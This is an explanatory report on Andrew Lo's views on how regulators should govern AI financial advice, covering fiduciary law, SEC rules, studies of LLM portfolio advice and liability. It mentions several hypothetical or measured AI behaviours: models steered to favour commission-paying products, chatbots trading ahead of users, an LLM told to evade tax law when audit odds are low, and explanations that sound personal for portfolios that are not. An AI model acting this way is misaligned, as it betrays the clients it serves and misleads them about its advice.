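# Andrew W. Lo on how regulators should govern AI in financial services

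## Who is Andrew Lo, and what rules already govern financial advice?

Andrew W. Lo is a professor of finance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Sloan School of Management. He is also a principal investigator at CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and co-directs its FinTechAI programme (Woods, 2026, *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*). Economists know him best for the adaptive markets hypothesis, which treats a financial market as an ecosystem whose participants compete, make mistakes, learn, and either survive or drop out. The theory holds that a market can be efficient in one period and badly wrong in another, depending on who is trading and how well their habits fit current conditions. Some of Lo's outside ties bear on his views about regulation. He founded AlphaSimplex, a quantitative investment manager, in 1999. When the trade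 publication ThinkAdvisor interviewed him in 2021, he was a co-founder of the technology-driven firm QLS Advisors, a board member of the drug company Roivant Sciences, and a member of the Economic Advisory Committee of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. His MIT group is now trying to build an AI adviser that meets the legal standard for human advisers. His stake in that project looks more scholarly than commercial, because he plans to give the adviser away.

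Four of Lo's views bear on the regulation of AI in finance, and they date from different periods. Since 2024, at first in work with Jillian Ross of MIT, he has argued that an AI system giving financial advice should meet the duties that bind a human adviser. In 2026 he also warned that those duties have "no teeth" while an AI system cannot suffer for breaking them. His argument for rules that tighten and loosen with measured risk is older. It grew out of the 2008 financial crisis and appears in his 2017 book *Adaptive Markets*, and it was about banks and markets, not chatbots. He has also argued that regulators must catch up with the technology of the markets they watch, in a 2013 paper with the economist Andrei Kirilenko on algorithmic trading and again in the 2021 interview.

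Many Americans already say they use AI to help manage their personal finances. Woods cites a TD Bank figure that the share rose from 10% to 55% in a year. That includes budgeting, so the share who take investment advice from AI is probably smaller, and one bank's figures are weak evidence for such a steep rise. But even a fraction of that 55% would be tens of millions of people.

### What a human adviser owes a client

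The main US statute on financial advice is the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It covers people and firms who are in the business of advising others, for pay, about securities such as shares, bonds and funds. Larger advisers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, and most smaller ones register with their state. In 1963, the Supreme Court found in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* that the Act imposes a fiduciary duty on advisers, though Congress did not spell one out. The SEC published its current interpretation of that duty in 2019.

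Fiduciary duty is the legal duty to act in a client's best interest. It consists of a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Suppose a client, Ruth, is 61 and has saved $300,000. She plans to retire at 65, needs $50,000 next year for a new roof, and sold all her shares in a panic the last time the market fell.

The duty of care governs the quality of the advice. In *Regulating Algorithmic Accountability in Financial Advising*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Wayne Wang of the University of California, Berkeley, writes that under this duty the SEC expects advisers to act in the client's best interest when giving advice, try to get the best execution of trades, and monitor to the extent that the two sides have agreed. Ruth's adviser therefore has to find out about the roof and the panic, and investigate the investments, before recommending anything. If the adviser manages her money continuously, the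 adviser also has to keep checking that the portfolio suits her, since one that was right for her at 61 may be wrong by 64.

The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to put the client's interest first. If the adviser earns more when Ruth buys an annuity (a contract that turns savings into regular income) from an affiliated insurer, the adviser must either remove that conflict or explain it to her fully and fairly and obtain her informed consent. Her consent does not excuse bad advice. If the annuity would lock up the money for the roof, the adviser has still failed in the duty of care.

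Suitability is the older standard for brokers, who execute trades for customers and often recommend them too. It requires that a recommendation fit the client's whole situation, including age, income, time horizon, need for cash and attitude to risk. A fund of small technology companies might suit a 30-year-old with the same savings as Ruth and a high tolerance for risk, but it would be a poor fit for her on almost every count. A suitable recommendation need not be the best one available. Two funds with the same holdings may both suit Ruth even if one charges five times as much. An adviser who owes her a fiduciary duty has to consider that difference. The adviser's recommendations must also be suitable, since unsuitable advice cannot be in the client's best interest.

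Brokers have faced a stricter standard since 30 June 2020, when Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI) took effect. It requires them to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend securities, and it replaced FINRA's suitability rule for those recommendations. Under its four components, a broker must disclose the material facts about the relationship and its conflicts, take care over the recommendation (including its cost), address conflicts through written policies, and maintain a system for complying with the whole rule. Firms must also eliminate sales contests that reward staff for selling particular securities within a limited period, even if they disclose the conflict.

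The largest remaining difference between brokers and advisers is how long their duties last. Wang notes that Reg BI applies when a broker makes a recommendation, while an adviser's fiduciary duty continues throughout the relationship. If Ruth buys a bond fund from a broker in March and interest rates jump in September, the broker doesn't have to call her unless they agreed on monitoring, but an adviser who manages her account has to reconsider the holding.

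Automated advice came under these rules well before chatbots did. In February 2017, the SEC's staff issued guidance on robo-advisers, which are services that give automated investment advice, usually based on a questionnaire and fixed rules. The staff took the position that a registered robo-adviser owes its clients the same fiduciary duty as any other investment adviser. They focused on three problems specific to automation: how a firm explains its algorithm and the algorithm's limits to people who may never speak to an employee, whether the questionnaire gathers enough information to support suitable advice, and whether the firm tests and supervises its code. A service that asked Ruth for her age and appetite for risk, but not whether she would soon need cash, would be hard to defend under that guidance, even if the program followed its rules exactly. Staff guidance does not have the force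 of law, but the fiduciary duty comes from the 1940 Act, so it applies to newer technology without a new rule.

### A registered firm's AI and a general chatbot

Large language models (LLMs), such as the models behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A registered adviser that uses one still has all its usual duties to clients. Theodore Edwards, a partner at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, described what those duties require in Law360 (2026). Under the duty of care, the firm has to understand the tool's data and assumptions and be able to explain in plain English why the tool is fit for its use. It needs a reasonable basis for relying on the output, which for investment work may mean testing the tool against past markets or under simulated stress. It also has to monitor the tool after launch, and if the tool goes wrong, it should identify the affected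 clients and correct the problem.

The duty of loyalty is harder to apply to AI than the duty of care. Edwards gives the example of a model that optimises for the adviser's revenue, or that favours trades with particular counterparties. A human adviser who steers Ruth toward the affiliated insurer's annuity generally knows about the commission. A firm that bought its model from a vendor may not know that the model favours the same annuity, and so cannot disclose the conflict. Edwards therefore treats testing as part of loyalty as well as care, and doubts that a stock sentence saying the firm "may use AI" is enough where AI does important work.

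Ruth can also skip the firm and type the same facts into a general chatbot. It is unsettled whether that makes the company behind the chatbot her investment adviser. The 1940 Act defines an adviser as someone in the business of giving advice about securities for pay. A company that charges a monthly subscription and tells Ruth which funds to hold appears to do something close to that. But the company can deny that securities advice is its business, because it sells an all-purpose tool that also writes letters and debugs code. The Act also excludes publishers of general-circulation publications, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to an investment newsletter because its advice was impersonal. A chatbot that answers Ruth's question about her own $300,000 is much more personal than a newsletter, so the precedent protects AI companies less well than it protects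 the financial press.

SEC officials have raised the problem without resolving it. The law firm Proskauer describes a December 2025 speech in which Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, asked whether an AI agent might itself need to register, and who is liable when its output is wrong. According to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026), Daly still considered it an open question in early 2026 whether AI tools might count as marketing or as investment advice, or require registration. For now, a registered firm must ask Ruth about her roof, but no clear rule requires a chatbot's developer to do the same.

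Some products fall between the two cases. Retail brokerages have begun to offer trading through AI agents, which can act on a customer's behalf as well as talk. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee pressed the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, for the agency's view of brokerage and advice delivered by AI agents. They were concerned, among other things, about what the broker is responsible for and how the AI's developer is held accountable. The broker is a regulated firm, but Reg BI applies to recommendations, and it may be hard to tell whether an agent that carries out a customer's vague instruction has recommended anything.

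### The abandoned rule of 2023

In July 2023 the SEC tried to regulate this technology by proposing new requirements for brokers and advisers that use "covered technology" in their dealings with investors. According to Wang, the term included any tool that "optimizes, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investor behaviour. A firm would have had to identify every conflict of interest in its use of such a tool and eliminate or neutralise it, rather than just tell the customer about it. If a trading app's algorithm prompted Ruth to trade more often because the firm earned money on each trade, the firm would have had to change the algorithm, whatever she had agreed to in the terms of service.

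The SEC argued that one biased algorithm can reach many investors at once and exploit each person's weaknesses. Wang objects that the definition was so broad that it would have covered a spreadsheet, as SEC commissioner Hester Peirce had also complained. He adds that the Investment Company Institute, which represents the fund industry, put the cost over the first decade at $30 billion, triple the SEC's projection. He also argues that AI creates no fundamentally new conflicts of interest, since biased advice and excessive trading come from how firms pay their people.

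Wang is persuasive about the breadth of the definition but less so about old conflicts. The motive in Edwards's examples is old, but disclosure works only when the firm knows what it has to disclose, and a firm can run a biased model without knowing it. Wang partly concedes this in the preferred remedy, under which firms would publish performance measures comparing AI recommendations with other recommendations, and the SEC would require testing and oversight of AI systems.

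The proposal never took effect. The SEC withdrew it, along with 13 other pending proposals, in *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025), dated 12 June 2025 and effective five days later. The agency gave no verdict on the merits in the notice, stating only that it did not intend to issue final rules and would start again with a new proposal if it chose to act. The SEC's entry for the rule, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), records the same decision. The other 13 included a 2022 proposal to bar advisers from outsourcing certain services without first meeting set requirements, which might have applied to firms that rent their AI from a vendor.

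### What the SEC told advisers in autumn 2026

With no special rule in place, the SEC has relied on the general duties and its power to inspect firms. In October 2026 the agency's investment management director told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, as The Professions Cloud reported in *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). The same month the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for fiscal year 2027, which list the subjects its inspectors will concentrate on. The priorities use "super intelligence" throughout to mean artificial intelligence in general, including ordinary systems. Hunter (2026) explains in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities* that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use that name.

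The SEC's 2027 exam priorities include threats from "super intelligence" alongside much older concerns such as fee conflicts and complex products, and examiners will also review brokers' compliance with Reg BI, according to Almazora (2026) in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*. InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) describes examiners' questions about how firms train and supervise staff who use AI. In December the SEC restated the duties of care and loyalty in its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, but that document covers only the voting of clients' shares.

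For registered firms, Lo's position that AI advice should meet the existing duties is already close to official policy. Enforcing it is harder because clients and examiners first have to know where firms use AI. Green (2026), in *RIAs flag AI risk in Form ADV more often than they admit*, reports on a study of 388 brochures in which registered advisers describe their business to clients. In the study, 23.7% disclosed that the firm used AI and 27.6% mentioned AI as a risk, though the researchers cautioned that the result depends on how one counts. If a brochure mentions only the risk, a client cannot tell from it whether AI had any part in the advice.

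## Can an AI adviser meet the duties that bind human advisers?

Lo's answer in June 2026 was "no, not yet". According to Woods, current chatbots can give fairly solid guidance on general questions, such as why diversification matters, but Lo thinks that letting one invest on its own "would be a bad mistake at this time". He and Jillian Ross have been working since 2024 on what would change that answer, and their own experiment is some of the best evidence for his current answer.

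### A financial ethics module

Someone who hires an expert often cannot tell whether the expert is working for the client or for himself. Ruth, the 61-year-old saver with the leaking roof, may not know whether her adviser recommends an annuity because she needs one or because it pays a commission. Economists studied this principal-agent problem long before chatbots existed. *Generative AI from Theory to Practice* (Lo and Ross, 2024) starts from it and treats it as the same problem that AI researchers call alignment, which is whether a system pursues the aims of the people it is supposed to serve.

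LLMs make it harder for clients to check the advice they receive, because it is very difficult to trace an answer back to the training text or the part of the network that produced it. Lo and Ross call an LLM "inherently sociopathic", meaning that it imitates emotion without any deep model of what the other person feels, and so can deliver good and bad advice in the same pleasant tone. A human adviser who doesn't know the answer may hesitate. When Lo and Ross asked ChatGPT to explain mean reversion (the tendency of prices to return to their average) with references, it cited a real paper but gave the wrong authors and year, with no sign of doubt.

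Lo and Ross would start with existing law as the basis for a remedy. Seven Acts of Congress, from the Securities Act of 1933 to the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, are accompanied by a much larger body of regulations, court cases and industry codes. Lo and Ross describe this history as a "fossil record of all the ways that bad actors have exploited" investors. Securities lawyers become experts partly by studying old frauds, and Lo and Ross think engineers could build an LLM to do the same, faster and more completely. The result, which they call a "financial ethics module", would progress from guiding principles to details for particular institutions and people, much like a trainee's course of study.

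The module could then become a public standard. Lo and Ross want academics, regulators, technologists and finance practitioners to write it together, as a counterpart for robo-advisers to the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles used for company accounts. American companies report their profits under those common rules, so an auditor can check whether the accounts comply and an investor can compare two firms. An examiner checking whether a firm's chatbot took enough care over Ruth can apply a general duty but has no agreed rules like these.

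Lo and Ross acknowledge that a model that has learned every old fraud could also help someone commit a new one. Few people would object to an LLM that minimises a client's taxes within the law. But they imagine telling the same LLM to ignore the law as long as the chance of an audit and the chance of an auditor noticing anything each stay below 1%, and the penalty stays under $1,000. They propose using LLMs to detect fraud as well, which they expect to become an arms race. A related weakness of the accounting analogy is that accounting principles work partly because auditors and courts enforce them, and a module inside a chatbot has no such enforcement yet.

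*My Co-Pilot, My Friend* addresses the duties more directly. According to its abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026), Lo and Ross consider how LLMs differ from traditional robo-advisers in meeting the obligations of care and loyalty. The comparison matters because the SEC's 2017 guidance addressed robo-advisers, whose fixed rules an examiner can read. Nobody wrote a rule for how an LLM should weigh Ruth's age against her roof, so a firm has to test the model to find out how it does.

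The paper proposes a research agenda covering normative frameworks, compliance modules and regulatory co-design. These seem similar to the 2024 ideas. A compliance module sounds like the financial ethics module, and co-design sounds like the plan to have regulators help write the standard. The paper does not present a system that already complies. Woods reports that Lo plans to build his group's own version by training a model on all US laws, regulations and court cases that involve financial ethics, and adding specialised modules for empathy, humility and fairness.

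The fossil record is probably most useful for the duty of loyalty, because much of it concerns people who meant to cheat. But an adviser with no bad motive can still breach the duty of care by ignoring half of what the client said.

### A thousand invented clients

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested for that failure in April 2026. They invented 1,000 clients, each with an age, income, savings, debts, number of dependants, investment timeline, attitude to risk and several other traits. Older people tend to have more savings, which makes it hard to tell whether an adviser responded to age or savings. Ross and Lo therefore used Latin hypercube sampling, a method that covers the full range of each trait while keeping the traits almost unrelated. No correlation between the main numerical traits reached 0.07.

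Ross and Lo gave each profile to four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. They told each model to act as an experienced financial adviser, divide the client's money among 20 products, and explain its choices. The products ranged from savings accounts and Treasury bonds to index funds and cryptocurrency. Each model did this once without tools and once with web searches, which Ross and Lo required because the models almost never searched when merely allowed or encouraged to.

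The portfolios alone could not reveal which facts had driven them. So Ross and Lo grouped the products into seven classes and, for each class, fitted a surrogate model, a simpler statistical model that predicts the LLM's allocation from the client's traits. The surrogate gives each trait a share of the importance, and the shares add up to one. Feature concentration (FC) is the sum of the squared shares:

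FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

FC would be 0.1 if ten traits mattered equally, each with a share of 0.1, and 1 if only one trait mattered. Ross and Lo use the term "heuristic collapse" for advice that depends on only one or two of the many facts a client supplied. A high FC is evidence of heuristic collapse only if the surrogate also predicts the LLM's allocations well.

GPT-4o's allocations to shares are the clearest case, with the client's self-reported risk tolerance accounting for 88.2% of the importance. Squaring 0.882 gives 0.778, which is nearly all of the reported FC of 0.780, so the other traits together added only about 0.002. The surrogate also fitted well, explaining 88% of the variation in the allocations. If Ruth called herself an aggressive investor, GPT-4o would probably treat her much like a 30-year-old who said the same.

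GPT-5.4 did better. Risk tolerance had 55.3% of the importance for shares, which contributes 0.306 to FC. Even if one other trait had all the remaining importance, FC could not exceed about 0.51. The table gives the most important trait for each product class, without web search.

| Allocation to | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Risk tolerance, 88.2% | Risk tolerance, 55.3% |
| Tax-advantaged accounts | Education goal, 83.8% | Education goal, 72.5% |
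| Cash and savings | Risk tolerance, 82.4% | Liquid assets, 29.8% |
| Bonds | Risk tolerance, 74.4% | Risk tolerance, 51.9% |
| Real estate | Risk tolerance, 51.6% | Risk tolerance, 32.5% |
| Alternatives | Risk tolerance, 37.3% | Liquid assets, 21.5% |
| Target-date funds | Risk tolerance, 26.1% | Retirement goal, 20.0% |

A high share can be reasonable for the tax-advantaged products, which included a college savings plan, because a good human adviser would also first want to know whether the client was saving for someone's education. The results for stocks, bonds and cash are more troubling, because their suitability depends on much more than attitude to risk.

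Web search helped in some cases. It cut risk tolerance's share of GPT-4o's cash decision from 82.4% to 42.1%, but its share of the stock decision fell only to 80.8%. Ross and Lo describe the stock change as a 16% increase in concentration (FC), but a top share of 80.8% cannot produce an FC above 0.69, so it was presumably a decrease. With GPT-5.4 Mini, search raised risk tolerance's share of the stock decision from 53.5% to 62.5%.

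Search spread each client's money more widely across the products, but it also made different clients' portfolios more alike in all three GPT-5.4 models. Ross and Lo measured the overlap between pairs of clients on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical portfolios), and GPT-5.4's average rose from 0.36 to 0.43. Yet its explanations seemed, if anything, more personal with search. Two LLMs from other companies compared pairs of explanations for 100 clients. They rated the version with search more relevant to the client's profile 37% of the time and rated 60% of the pairs as ties. A compliance officer who read a sample of those explanations could easily miss that the portfolios had become less individual.

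Ross and Lo conclude that current LLMs are "likely not suitable financial advisors". Their experiment supports this conclusion for the four models they tested, but it has several limits. All four models came from one company, which has since released newer ones. The clients were invented, and some had combinations of traits that would be rare in real people. The models received each client's whole profile at once and answered once, whereas a human adviser's duty of care starts with asking questions. Ross and Lo did not give the same profiles to human advisers, so the results don't show whether people would do better.

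The gap between GPT-4o and its successors is also large. Risk tolerance accounted for 88.2% of the importance for shares in GPT-4o, but between 53.5% and 68.9% in the three newer models. Ross and Lo are right that size alone did not fix the problem, since the full GPT-5.4 did no better than Mini on this measure. But one generation of models made a considerable difference, which fits the view that AI can't meet these duties yet better than the view that it never will. Newer models also disagree with one another. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), subtitled "Same Client, Different Advice", tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on the same clients. Some disagreement is acceptable, because more than one portfolio can suit a client, but Ruth's retirement plan would depend partly on which app she used.

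### Is it enough to follow the client's stated attitude to risk?

A larger study by Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, was more favourable. They asked 32 LLMs for portfolios for 64 investor profiles and found the advice generally suitable. The portfolios' historical performance was similar to that of professionally managed benchmarks. Larger models responded more to the investor's characteristics than smaller ones did, and the study found no evidence of gender discrimination, which does occur in human advice.

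Both teams found that LLMs closely follow the client's stated risk tolerance. Ross and Lo report that Fieberg and colleagues consider this broadly appropriate under modern portfolio theory. In the simplest version of that theory, investors who face the same market should split their money between shares and safe assets based only on how much risk they will accept. On that view, the 88.2% is close to what an adviser should aim for.

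Ross and Lo reply that people report their risk tolerance badly, overstating it when markets rise and understating it after losses, so advice that matches what they report can be wrong from the start. More importantly, they argue that suitability covers a client's capacity for risk as well as willingness to take it. After three good years in the market, Ruth might sincerely describe herself as aggressive, but she would still need the roof money next year and a retirement income soon after, with little time to recover from a crash.

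The studies also disagree partly because their designs differ. Fieberg and colleagues varied their investors' risk preferences, home country, sustainability preferences, gender and experience. None of those is a good measure of how much a client can afford to lose, so their test could not have detected the failure that Ross and Lo found. Ross and Lo have the stronger case on the legal question, because the suitability standard lists age, income and need for cash separately from attitude to risk.

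### What happened when real investors used an assistant

Advice can fall short of the legal standard and still leave people better off. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied a US wealth management platform that introduced an assistant running on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data link investors' questions and the AI's answers to the investors' trades. Investors started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could compare changes in new users' behaviour with changes among investors who had not yet started.

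Adoption raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. Investors who diversify poorly give up expected return at a given level of risk. Adoption reduced this "return loss" by an average of 0.43 percentage points, which would be worth about $1,290 a year on savings of $300,000. The investors with the least diversified portfolios gained more than twice as much.

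A temporary revision of the assistant's standing instructions strengthens the case that the AI caused the change. According to *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026), the platform rewrote the instructions in December 2025 to encourage specific recommendations, then reversed the decision in January. The fund share of purchases rose by 8 points while the new instructions were in force and fell by 8 points afterwards.

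That is encouraging for the use of index funds, but it is rather worrying for loyalty. If a platform can shift its customers' purchases by editing a hidden instruction, a broker could do the same to sell whatever pays it most. Lo has this risk in mind. Woods notes that a brokerage could instruct its model to favour products that generate commissions.

Baldinger measured diversification, which is only part of suitability. An index fund is usually a better choice than three technology stocks for Ruth's retirement savings, but a poor one for the money she needs for her roof next year. Gupta also worries about uniform advice, because one Vanguard fund, VTI, accounted for 54% of the AI's recommendations in the sample.

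The benefit may depend on what people ask. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily stock recommendations from several LLMs. They found that the portfolios were undiversified and that the picks mostly followed media attention and earned no statistically significant abnormal returns. On Baldinger's platform, by contrast, when the investor had not mentioned a particular stock, about 90% of the AI's buy recommendations were for funds.

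### Expertise, suitability and Lo's forecasts

Lo's confidence in LLMs' financial knowledge is compatible with his doubts about them as advisers. In 2024 Lo and Ross had "no doubt" that LLMs could already give "mediocre—but acceptable" financial advice. But a model can correctly explain why someone close to retirement should hold fewer shares, then give age almost no weight when it builds a portfolio for a 61-year-old. The weakness found in the experiment was in applying financial knowledge to all the facts about one person.

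Lo told Woods that AI could support or handle roughly 80% of advisory work, including routine questions, account maintenance and standard planning, and leave people the 20% that needs judgment, creativity and personal trust. That looks optimistic for current models, because choosing a mix of ordinary funds for an ordinary client would seem to belong in the 80%, and the GPT models relied too heavily on risk tolerance in a similar task. For now, he recommends using AI to frame questions and map out options before talking to a human adviser.

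Lo's timetable has lengthened from the two or three years he spoke of in 2024. By July 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), he was predicting that LLMs would be technically able to make real investment decisions for clients within five years. The article opens with Lo ignoring ChatGPT's advice to sell shares in the biotech company Moderna, after which the price plunged. One good stock call is very weak evidence of skill, and it has little to do with whether a model can look after a particular client.

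The "not yet" of June 2026 is consistent with the 2025 forecast, which concerns technical capability and has until mid-2030 to come true. It is harder to reconcile with the earlier forecast, whose period ends in 2027. Lo still believes that AI will eventually make independent investment decisions for people, but Woods lists better models, policy changes, government protections and better consumer understanding among the requirements, and gives no date.

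## Who should answer for bad advice from an AI?

Lo would not be fully satisfied even with a model that weighed every fact about Ruth correctly, because nobody could punish it for acting against her interests. In April 2026 he told CNBC that AI clearly has the financial expertise already but lacks the fiduciary duty, because it cannot suffer for a mistake "to the same degree that a human advisor does". According to PYMNTS's *MIT Expert Finds Limits in AI’s Ability to Offer Financial Advice*, Lo noted that a human adviser who breaches the duty can face regulatory penalties, civil liability and criminal charges. He said the idea of putting the client first "has no teeth" without responsibility or legal liability.

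Lo put it more bluntly in a talk at MIT Sloan, quoted in Vereckey's *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?*. He said that if chatbots give bad advice, or trade ahead of their users to profit from the users' orders, "they will not go to prison". In an earlier TEDx talk, *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?* (Lo, 2024), he criticised an early ChatGPT for telling anyone who had lost a quarter of their savings to consider rebalancing and buying more. He said a human who gave all such clients that advice "could be prosecuted" for ignoring their particular needs. By 2026 he was impressed by ChatGPT's answer to the same question, but still worried about the lack of consequences.

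For now, Lo tells users that "you need to bear responsibility". He suggests that they ask a model what information it is missing, make it state its assumptions, and have a second model criticise the answer. He says they should not yet let AI agents invest for them. He also thinks Wall Street is right to be cautious, and in an interview with ThinkAdvisor (2025) he pointed to Knight Capital, a trading firm that a software error nearly destroyed in 2012.

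This is sensible self-defence, but fiduciary law exists largely because clients can't check expert advice for themselves. Asking the model to explain its advice may not help much either, since Ross and Lo found that it can give personal-sounding explanations for portfolios that aren't personalised. And many people don't check. Wealth Professional's *Two thirds of AI users already take money advice from chatbots* cites a poll in which about 85% of those who had asked generative AI for financial advice acted on it.

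### One bad recommendation, delivered three ways

Suppose Ruth follows advice to put all $300,000, including the $50,000 for her roof, into a fund of technology shares, and the fund falls by 30%. She now has $210,000, a roof to pay for and only a few years until retirement. The advice was unsuitable whoever gave it, but her chance of redress depends on how she received it.

A human adviser who passes on bad advice from an AI tool is liable for it. Jiaying Jiang, a law professor at the University of Florida, told CNBC that an adviser with a fiduciary duty can breach it by relaying AI recommendations that are not in the client's best interest, and that the AI company would not be liable. The SEC could fine the adviser or bar him from the industry. Ruth could also seek compensation, but in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can use the 1940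 Act to cancel an advisory contract and recover what they paid under it, but not to claim damages. She would have to seek her $90,000 under state law or through arbitration. The adviser is unlikely to go to prison, because the Act's criminal penalties are for wilful violations, and careless trust in software would rarely qualify.

It is less clear how much checking the adviser should have done, or whether he could recover his losses from the AI vendor. Greenwood (2026) notes in *Loyal Agent Evals* that OpenAI's agreement with business customers describes the two sides as independent contractors and not as each other's agents. That would weaken any claim that OpenAI owed the adviser loyalty.

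Lo's contrast also makes some human advisers look better than they are, because not all of them are fiduciaries, as IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice* points out. A Labor Department rule that would have extended fiduciary duty to more advice on moving workplace retirement savings failed after the Trump administration stopped defending it in court.

If the recommendation came from a registered firm's automated service, the firm still owes Ruth its full fiduciary duty even though no human chose the fund, and both the SEC and Ruth can pursue the firm. A company can suffer for its software's errors, even though the software can't. Faulty code at Knight Capital lost the firm's owners most of their investment, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million the following year.

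Fault would be hard to prove here. A loss alone does not show a breach of the duty of care, and the firm might have tested its model on thousands of invented clients without including one like Ruth. No regulator has said how much testing of an LLM is enough. Perhaps no employee knew that the model ignored clients' need for cash, which would make personal punishment less likely than for a human adviser. Lo's objection therefore has some force even when the firm itself can pay.

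It is much stronger if Ruth got the recommendation from a general chatbot. Jiang thinks AI companies are not fiduciaries because they do not currently receive compensation for retail investment advice. Paid subscriptions make that debatable, and no court has settled it. Ruth could try to sue for negligence or misleading marketing, but product liability law mostly covers injury and damaged property, and her loss is purely financial. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) contrasts the client of a licensed adviser, who has a formal route to redress, with the chatbot user, who just "has the advice". That is slightly too bleak, since a company that owes no fiduciary duty can still be liable for deceiving its customers. But Ruth would have to show that someone owed her a duty before she could argue that they breached it.

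### What chatbot companies promise their users

The companies' terms of service would make her case harder. Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none of the four companies accepted a duty of loyalty or care. All four warned that answers might be inaccurate, disclaimed warranties and professional advice, made users responsible for how they used the output, and limited their own liability. Google told users in capital letters not to rely on its services for financial advice. Premium plans generally gave users more access under the same legal terms.

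Greenwood sees this as a choice that companies could reverse. Firms that sell software to lawyers often agree to act as the lawyers' confidential agents, because otherwise clients might lose the legal protection for their communications. The seller of an AI financial agent could likewise promise specific duties in its contract, such as revealing any commission that influenced a recommendation, and Ruth could sue if it broke the promise.

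To show how this might work, Greenwood wrote a sample contract and tested GPT-4o mini under it. Another LLM judged that the model passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. Only two of the 40 tested for a conflict of interest, so the result is weak evidence that the model would be loyal. A contract also makes the duty enforceable only if the company behind the model has agreed to be bound.

### Lo has not said who should pay

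At an online event for Harvard alumni, an interviewer asked Lo who is liable for bad advice from AI. According to Harvard Griffin GSAS's *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?*, he replied that "right now, there is no legal liability". He said that corporations bear some liability as legal persons, but that society ultimately places liability on humans. He added that LLMs are tools, not fiduciaries. The "AI fiduciary doctrine" has not yet been written, and he urged lawmakers to start drafting guardrails.

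Lo did not say whether the developer, the firm that deploys the model, the adviser or the user should answer for bad advice. When he tells users to bear responsibility, he is warning them about their present position, not proposing that they should pay. The abstract of his November 2026 paper with Ross, as given in Legal Theory Blog, names no liable party either.

The omission matters for Lo's own project, an open-source adviser he hopes to release for people whom financial firms don't serve. He is also working with institutions that could build the same models into their own tools. A registered firm that used the model to advise Ruth would answer for the advice. If she downloaded it herself, nobody would have been paid for the advice, so the 1940 Act probably would not apply, and she might have no company to sue. Lo's adviser could behave exactly as a fiduciary should, yet its users might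 have no way to enforce that duty in court.

Lo has been more specific about checks before release. Human advisers must pass examinations such as the Series 65, and he wants similar but perhaps tougher tests for LLMs. A certificate would record that a particular model had shown competence in certain areas on a particular date and with a particular data set. To catch heuristic collapse, the exam would need to test the model on many different clients as well as on its knowledge of finance. Even a good exam would not compensate Ruth if a certified model gave her bad advice.

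### Duties that fine print cannot waive

Some legal scholars are more willing to name a responsible party. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, a 2026 article, Marks would place duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on the deployer, the company that offers the AI system to users. Lo thinks the doctrine is unwritten, but Marks argues that courts can apply existing fiduciary law without new legislation. They would look at how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself in conversation, and how people relied on it. Marks would not let a company that wins a client's trust this way escape these duties through boilerplate terms of service.

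This test is hard to apply to a general chatbot. Marks distinguishes systems that companies market as advisers from those that never claimed the authority users give them. Lo's own recommended prompt for retirement planning begins, "Assume you are a fee-only fiduciary advisor." If Ruth types that and the chatbot draws up a personal plan, she has supplied the role but the chatbot has accepted it, so a court could reasonably rule either way.

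Lange (2026) also argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that contract terms cannot cancel a duty that a company has taken on through its product's design, and suggests how to divide responsibility between companies. Whoever sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, while whoever controls monitoring and revision owes care and good faith. If a developer trained a model to favour certain funds, the breach of loyalty would be the developer's. Lange leaves open who is responsible for models that users run on their own computers, and Lo's free adviser might raise the same problem. Lange also acknowledges a rival theory that fiduciary duties are just default contract terms. If that theory is right, companies have a better argument that clear fine print can remove those duties.

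In a 2023 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Jack Solowey relies instead on the common law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A developer's liability would depend on whether its words and conduct would lead a reasonable user to think the LLM had authority to give investment advice. Advertising the LLM as an adviser would count against the developer, and an express warning would count in its favour. A developer could also be liable for negligently training or supervising the model.

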